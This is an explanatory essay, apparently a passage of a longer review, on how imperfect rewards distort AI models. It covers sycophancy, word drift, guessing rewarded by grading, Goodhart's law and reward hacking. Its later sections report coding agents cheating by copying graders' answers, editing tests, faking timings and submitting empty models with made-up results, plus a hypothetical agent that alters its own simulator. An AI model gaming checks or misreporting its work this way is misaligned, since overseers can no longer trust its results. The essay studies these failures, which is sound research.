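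The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the new signal, so it is unclear how much the buttons contributed.

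People who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons are usually rating answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse. A user who is wrong may well give a thumbs-down to a correction.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who trialled the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. If people like being agreed with, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and the trial.

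OpenAI has since said that it will test models for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user ratings are good.

### Goblins

Sycophancy is hard to count because people can disagree about whether a reply is flattering or merely polite. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a distortion that is much easier to measure, the models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

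OpenAI found the cause after the habit of mentioning goblins grew stronger in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company examined.

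OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as training went on, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a change that makes goblins more likely in one can make them more likely in the other.

OpenAI had also reused its models' answers as examples in later training. Many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin". That model never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. This resembles the loop in predictive policing, where the system's own decisions supply its next training data. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered the words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so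 the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to the model's instructions in Codex, its coding tool.

Mentioning goblins too often does little harm, but a reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could spread overconfidence in the same way, and searching for a particular word would not reveal it.

### Raters, reward model or optimisation?

In the example with the 62% preference, the reward model correctly measured what raters preferred, and the fault lay in their judgements. A larger reward model or more ratings from the same people would reproduce the bias more precisely. Sharma and colleagues' finding suggests that real sycophancy comes at least partly from raters. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o probably had the same fault, made worse by the weight OpenAI gave it relative to its other signals.

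The goblins appeared because OpenAI wanted a playful style and, it says, unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. It doesn't say whether human raters liked those metaphors, so the preference may have started with people or with the way the company turned "playful" into a score. A reward model can also introduce errors when the raters' choices don't fit its formula. For example, if most raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can match all these preferences.

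Optimisation then amplifies any bias in the reward. In the example, it raised agreement from 20% to 97%, although the raters were split 62 to 38. Stronger optimisation can even turn a decrease in agreement into an increase, because the formula gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, even when answers of that type score lower on average. Suppose every correction scores 1.0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.8 and the other one scores 1.8, for an average of 0.9. With weaker optimisation (β = 1), training makes agreement slightly rarer. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.1), it multiplies the odds of agreement by about 300, almost entirely by making the answers that score 1.8 more common. A developer who compared only the average scores would have expected training to reduce sycophancy.

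Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 would limit agreement in the original example to about 40%, but it would also weaken everything useful that the model learns from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the bonus and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. The penalty does not reduce the 20% agreement that the model started with, which needs a different remedy. It also requires software that can recognise when an answer endorses a false belief, and a model trained against such software may learn to agree in ways that the software misses.

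### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Human raters also affect how certain a model sounds. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Grading with an answer key instead of raters would remove the reward for flattery, but a model could still gain points by guessing when it doesn't know the answer.

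*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The researchers asked one model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong ones.

Next-token prediction causes part of the problem, even if the training text contains no errors. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text, the way it can learn spelling. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a base model's hallucination rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

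Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 20% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

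Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, nine of which graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their scores on such tests, so a model can tend to guess rather than abstain even if nobody trains it on the tests.

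*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model, so it could have correctly answered some of the questions it had skipped.

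In a test of a simple way to reduce hallucinations, four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy. A company that wanted the highest accuracy score would have a reason not to use this method.

### Does changing the score change the behaviour?

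It is hard to dispute that guessing can raise a model's expected score, but it is less clear how many hallucinations this explains. A model may give a wrong answer because guessing is rewarded, or because it has no usable estimate of how likely it is to be right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate their effects by experiment.

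Experiments that change the training reward give some support to the argument about incentives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded the model Qwen3-8B for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, though it gave somewhat fewer correct answers in total. By itself, the rule would give full reward to a model that never answered, so the size of the reward for abstaining matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

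Kalai and colleagues instead propose stating the penalty in each test question so that a model can adjust its caution. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon told the models to abstain unless their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have stayed the same or gone up.

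The models' behavior depended on the wording and almost not at all on the number. These models already abstained so often that the rate had little room to rise, but Moon found much the same in other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. Larger commercial models do better. Moon reports that in the case study by Kalai and colleagues, all four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each still scored less than it would have by abstaining on every question.

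These results don't refute the claim that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, but they suggest that new instructions in the tests will not be enough unless developers also train models to follow them, which may be difficult. Moon trained a model with 7 billion parameters on thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds behaved more sensibly, answering fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, that version went back to answering most questions. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 93% of them, up from 5% without the request.

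## What happens when an imperfect objective is optimised hard?

Flattery and guessing can raise a model's score without making its answers better. A score may track quality well among ordinary answers but poorly among the answers that training pushes a model towards. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers have measured the effect in language models and proved theorems about how bad it can get. The theorems' conclusions are more alarming than the experimental results, but they depend on stronger assumptions.

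### Four ways a proxy can fail

Suppose a website ranks answers by length because longer answers have usually been better. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy like this can fail:

- *Regressional*: Length depends partly on quality and partly on other things, such as a habit of rambling. The longest answers tend to have more of both, so they are not as good as their length suggests.
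- *Extremal*: The website learned its rule from short answers. The very longest answers are outside that range, and the rule may not hold there.
- *Causal*: Well-informed writers produce answers that are both longer and better. If the website asks everyone for more words, it gets the length without the knowledge.
- *Adversarial*: Writers who know about the ranking pad their answers to get to the top.

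Any inexact measure has regressional error, but the harm is limited. Suppose a score equals quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of an answer is then

average quality + (score − average score) × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 10 points above the mean is only 5 points better on average. A higher score always means higher expected quality, so stricter selection does no harm, but it improves quality by less than it raises the score.

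Extremal error can make stricter selection harmful. Suppose an answer of L words has a quality of L − L²/2000. Quality peaks at 1,000 words and falls back to zero at 2,000. But it is 95 at 100 words and 180 at 200 words, so someone who had seen only short answers would think that it rises almost in proportion to length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that extremal error is harder to anticipate than regressional error, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

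### Measuring over-optimisation

To find out when a reward model's scores stop tracking quality, researchers need many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters.

The researchers used the gold model to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

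They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. (For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) As d grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly over-optimisation cancels them. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. The gold score there would be 1.0, but choosing the best of 60,000 would give only 0.66. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

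Larger proxy models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, but the team compared only two sizes.

If the errors were normally distributed, as described above, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues therefore think the fall came mainly from extremal error, as the language model's answers became less like those the proxy was trained on.

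The experiment measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it leaves out faults in the raters' judgement, such as a preference for flattery. Gao and colleagues think their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

Later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. It replaced the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters and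 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a new formula that also accounts for the amount of preference data, and report that it explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

### Rare but enormous errors

The harm from over-optimisation also depends on how often a reward model makes very large errors. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values are extremely rare, as with people's heights, and heavy-tailed if they are more common, as with wealth.

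*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the KL penalty used in training on human feedback. It proves that if the reward errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies (rules for choosing actions or answers) reach any level of true quality. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

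For example, suppose errors are independent of quality and the chance of an error of at least x is 1/x². One answer in a trillion then has an error of a million or more. If a model gives such answers 1% of the time, its average reward rises by at least 10,000 points, although its answers are no better and its KL divergence is only about 0.22. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors that large 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 5 billion, and the penalty would easily prevent it.

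*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast without a penalty. Normally distributed errors make the proxy only slightly misleading. But if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the highest-scoring options can get worse as their scores rise.

Kwa and colleagues found reassuring signs that the reward models they measured were light-tailed, but they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future sources of reward may have them. With light tails, hard optimisation can also go wrong if errors grow as answers become less familiar, which is how Gao and colleagues explain the fall in their gold scores.

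### Leaving out something people value

The proxies so far were noisy measures of overall quality. Designers may also leave out something people care about, because it is hard to measure or nobody thought of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Its key assumption is that resources are limited and every attribute uses some of them.

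"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a system maximises a proxy that omits some attributes, and it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

One of their examples is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6 and none can fall below zero.

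| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After using spare resources | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The proxy is useful at first because the platform has spare resources. Once these are used up, the system can raise revenue and engagement quality only by reducing diversity and well-being.

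The argument depends heavily on the resource assumption, which fits competing attributes better than attributes that support one another. If a healthier community attracted more advertising, for example, raising well-being would make more revenue possible, and maximising revenue would favour protecting well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the losses can be as large as you like under two further conditions. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth raises two objections to this result. First, omitted attributes may not be able to fall that far, in which case optimising the proxy may even leave people better off than before. Second, the condition on large changes excludes any account of value that sets a limit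 on how bad things can get, although a proxy can fail on those accounts too.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and that any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. The platform meets the condition, because with well-being at zero the highest possible total is 17.3, below the starting total of 18. But the result concerns only the long run, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the decline will begin.

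The model is also limited to proxies that omit attributes. A proxy can instead include everything that matters but give it the wrong weight, or measure something merely correlated with what matters. Adding every missing attribute to an objective would therefore not make it safe. Neth shows that the theorem about omitted attributes extends to some correlated proxies.

### One wrong value can be enough

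*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute but trade them off incorrectly. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its proxy includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The budget is fixed, so buying cheaper ingredients allows more meals but lowers satisfaction. The researchers prove that any outcome where one attribute can rise only if another falls is the best outcome under some proxy of this kind. Optimising such a proxy could lead the restaurant to serve as many meals as possible to customers who get no satisfaction.

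They also consider a much stricter kind of training, which guarantees that the system's values differ from people's in at most a small share, β, of the possible states of the world. Values run from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, there is a finite number of states, N, and people value some more than others but give none a value of 1. A proxy counts as catastrophic here if enough optimisation of it always leads to the state that people value least. How bad that state is depends on which states the model includes. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can meet the guarantee exactly when β is at least 1/N, which means whenever the guarantee allows even one error.

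The proof assigns a value of 1 to the state that people value least and leaves every other value unchanged, so the system ranks that state highest.

In one illustration, a system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can continue straight or turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| State | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
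| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system is right about three of the four states, but it will cause a crash if it maximises its values. A weaker optimiser would cause crashes less often. In one formula that Cross and colleagues use, each state's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(k × value), where k is the strength of optimisation. If all four states start out equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1, 70% at k = 10 and more than 99.99% at k = 100.

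A developer would surely check the crash state in a system with four states. But a system with 20 switches has more than a million possible settings, and a test of 10,000 random settings has about a 99% chance of missing a single wrong one. If people consider some states perfect, a proxy has to get all of those wrong, as well as the worst state, to be catastrophic, so the check can allow more errors. With 1,000 states, 100 of them perfect, a catastrophic proxy needs at least 101 errors.

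The theorem proves that such proxies exist, but not that training would find one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a version with infinitely many states they describe their catastrophic proxy as not particularly natural. It matches people's values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state. A network biased towards simple rules might be unlikely to learn such a spike. To estimate how unlikely, researchers would need to know which value functions training tends to produce, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

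### Treating a means as an end

Reward learning can produce harmful errors without such a coincidence. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An AI assistant that learns from her choices may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. It would then cook them more often, even though she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

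They show how serious this confusion can be with a model of three abstract states, which can be pictured as three kinds of day in a student's life. An ordinary day earns 0 points and has a 1% chance of being followed by a day of revision, which loses the student 1 point. After any day of revision, the student can either revise for another day or spend a day taking an exam worth 100 points and then return to ordinary life. Taking the exam at every opportunity earns 99 points every 102 days on average, or about 0.97 a day.

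Suppose a system that manages the student's time has almost the right objective, but counts a day of revision as worth 5 points. Taking every exam would earn it about 1.03 points a day, while revising forever would earn it 5, so it never lets the student take an exam. The student then loses a point every day, which is the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in their model any fixed amount of confusion between means and ends, however small, has this effect if the final reward is large and rare enough. They also show that the confusion can arise from a common method of reward learning, which assumes that people consider only the immediate reward when they choose between options. People often choose with the future in mind, so the method learns each state's usefulness for the future as if it were the reward for being there, even with unlimited comparisons of single steps.

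This result goes further than the railway theorem because a standard training method does find the bad proxy, at least in a world with three states. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the best states can't be revisited often and a system can linger in a useful but unrewarding one. They have not proved this, and they think their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings.

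### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

If every known proxy has some flaw, designers might hope to remove the flaws by describing what people want in more detail. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much detail a highly capable system would need. They consider objectives that designers fix in advance and that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them.

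Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best that a system can be expected to achieve if it knows nothing about the world or about what people want. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the expected result when a system that knows the world perfectly maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. A superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two baselines. Catastrophe in this sense means doing much worse than a harmless, useless system, regardless of how many people are harmed or whether they can recover.

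Their more concrete example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent raises the shutdown limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores look good, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has grown. The designers could rule out these two tricks once they knew about them, but could not list every other trick in advance.

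The main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about what people want if the system is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/a) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Here t is the safety threshold, and q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The bracketed term is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one with probability q. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because picking one out takes more information.

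The attainability, a, is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. A safe outcome is useful only if the system can reach it. If each safe outcome is attainable in only one possible world in a million, the designers need to supply about a million of them to be reasonably sure that one will be attainable. The factor 1/a is roughly the number of safe outcomes they need.

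In a simplified version of the model, each outcome is either safe (1) or unsafe (0), and q can be the share of outcomes that are safe. If that share is one in a million and the system must reach a safe outcome at least half the time, the part in brackets is about 9 bits. If attainability is also one in a million, the objective needs at least 9 million bits, or about 1.1 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

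Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, where an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them, which is more than any designer could supply. These numbers don't come from the theorem, and nobody has measured them for a real system.

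### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that people dislike a blackout on Monday would reveal nothing about whether they dislike one on Tuesday. Similarly, the learner described earlier learns nothing about unseen cases because it treats all rules as equally likely. Real preferences have far more structure, which is why a reward model can judge answers that no rater has seen.

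Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second version. They sort outcomes into groups and assume people value all outcomes in a group equally. A system can now generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. The formula stays the same, except that a becomes the chance of reaching at least some outcome in a group.

That change could greatly lower the minimum. Any particular future in which the grid runs safely, specified down to the last log entry, is almost impossible to bring about on purpose, but a capable system could nearly always bring about one from the group of all such futures. If its chance of doing so were 90%, the factor 1/a would fall from a million to about 1.1, and the minimum in the simplified example would fall from 9 million bits to 10. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe objective needs many more than 10 bits, though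 10 might still not be enough.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to help much. They assume that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme form of this assumption, the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, and the factor stays as large as before. The assumption may be reasonable for small groups of nearly identical futures, but it is hard to believe for a group as broad as "the grid runs safely". So the forbidding numbers depend on people's preferences generalising only across narrow groups.

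That assumption is somewhat plausible when a system is very capable. People's judgements come from familiar situations, and a system that searches widely may find outcomes unlike any of them. A reward model could generalise badly to those outcomes, as seems to have happened in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. But the theorem assumes such failures and does not derive them from facts about human preferences or neural networks.

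The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the system can bring about, that the system knows its environment, and that it finds the best possible policy. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model does not explicitly maximise an objective once in use, but leave open when it might behave as if it did.

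### Limiting the optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result in the same paper, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If a system starts from a selection of harmless, uninformed policies and is penalised for moving away from it, then some proxy and some level of optimisation will give better results than the status quo, however little information designers can provide. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. A weak push towards a slightly informative objective makes the better policies a little more likely without taking the system far from the harmless ones. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the push should be, and the improvement may be tiny.

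Developers already limit optimisation with the KL penalty, but it also prevents the model from learning useful behaviour that the starting model would almost never have produced. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, because the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, even a model that stays close to the starting model can earn a high reward for worthless answers.

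Early stopping means ending the optimisation when real results begin to get worse. On the platform described above, it would keep the total value of 19.5. But someone must notice the decline, and Neth points out that value may be hard to judge and that harm may appear only after a delay or have another cause. The system must also allow people to switch it off.

A platform could instead forbid its system from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain. With diversity and well-being held at 6, the platform would again reach 19.5, only half a point below the best possible result. But its designers would have to protect attributes they can't measure or may not have thought of.

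Another option is a quantiliser, a design by Taylor that Cross and colleagues recommend investigating. A maximiser takes the action with the highest score, while a quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring actions, such as the top 1%. If a railway has 20 switches and the one setting that causes a crash is wrongly given the highest score, a maximiser would cause the crash every time. A 1% quantiliser would choose among about 10,500 settings, so it would cause the crash about once in 10,500 attempts.

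But the quantiliser would choose the best setting just as rarely. It can make any action, disastrous or brilliant, at most 100 times as likely as random choice would. Choosing from a smaller top share improves the average score but weakens the protection. Quantilisers also help little if many high-scoring actions are dangerous. With the four-state junction, for example, choosing from the top half would cause a crash half the time.

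The remaining approach is to keep updating the objective as people see what the system does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can lead to the best possible state if the proxy always tracks the attributes that currently matter most and least, while the others stay constant. Neth objects that people who could measure all of that would hardly need a proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate a more modest benefit from dividing reinforcement learning into k equal stages and training a new reward model for each. The final gold score should rise by βd ln k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each stage add up. The regressional part of the error would remain.

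Marklund and colleagues add that a system could ask people about outcomes it is unsure of, or infer what they want from its surroundings. Designers would then have less need to get the objective right at the start, but people would have to spend time giving feedback and understand the consequences well enough to make it useful. This approach also works only for mistakes that people can survive and correct. The operator of an electricity grid may not discover that the coding agent raised the safety limits until after a blackout.

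## Do current AI systems pursue the score instead of the task?

The coding agent that raised the grid's safety limits is hypothetical, but real systems also raise their scores in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In an early case from 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle through three of them repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

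Unlike that program, which had no concept of a race, today's language models can describe what a user wants, yet some still do something else to get a high score. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that write software, run it and revise it with little supervision. Developers usually check the result with automated tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected answers. Passing the tests is a proxy for working software. An agent can pass by writing good code, but also by editing the tests, copying the answers or writing code that works only on the cases tested. Researchers often call these other methods cheating, a term that describes the behaviour but not its cause.

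### What transcripts reveal

Researchers can search transcripts of an agent's actions, and often of its reasoning, for cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for OpenAI's model o3. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench problem, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, though the problems may also have been harder.

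One task called for a program that does a calculation quickly. Instead of calculating, o3's program looked up the answer that the grader had already worked out, and it interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. (On some other tasks it reliably answered yes.)

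METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results of 20 runs with each wording. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs. The number was still 16 when METR added "Please do not cheat", and it was 14 with "Please do not reward hack". When METR asked for methods that the task's designer likely intended, it was 19. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the experiment can't show whether any wording helped slightly, but a plain request clearly did not stop o3 from planning to cheat on this task.

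These searches probably miss some cases. METR checked one set of runs by an older Claude model for cheating, both by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but only the transcript review found two others, and only the score inspection found a fifth.

METR's reports from 2026 describe high rates of cheating in newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Rogero quotes the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, so it did not treat the results as a robust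 measure of the model's abilities.

### Tasks with no honest solution

It can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to say that 7 is not prime. An agent could pass that test by disobeying the instructions and adding a line of code that makes an exception for 7.

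The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. When a single expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of tasks based on real bugs in large software projects, but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles.

Wording mattered much more here than in METR's experiment. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strict ones. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. One possible reason is that the strict instructions, unlike "Please do not cheat", gave the model something else to do. On the large software projects, though, the stricter wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting agents hand a faulty task to a human worker was more effective there, cutting the rate to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. This option made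 much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

### Tasks with an honest solution

An agent that cheats on impossible tasks might not cheat when the task is possible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that they could complete honestly, such as finding certain records in a large log file. The agents could access files used for grading, as they can in many public benchmarks. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, where honest work would have taken about eight. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It found that the checker never opened the model, so it submitted an empty model file and made-up results.

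The share of runs with such behaviour ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then made the tasks harder to complete honestly, without adding new ways to cheat. The rate rose in all 13 models, reaching 1.8% and 1.2% in the two Claude models and 22.3% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The increases in the Claude models alone could be due to chance, but a rise in all 13 models is very unlikely to be.

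Of the cheating runs with visible reasoning, 72% included an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut would save time. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

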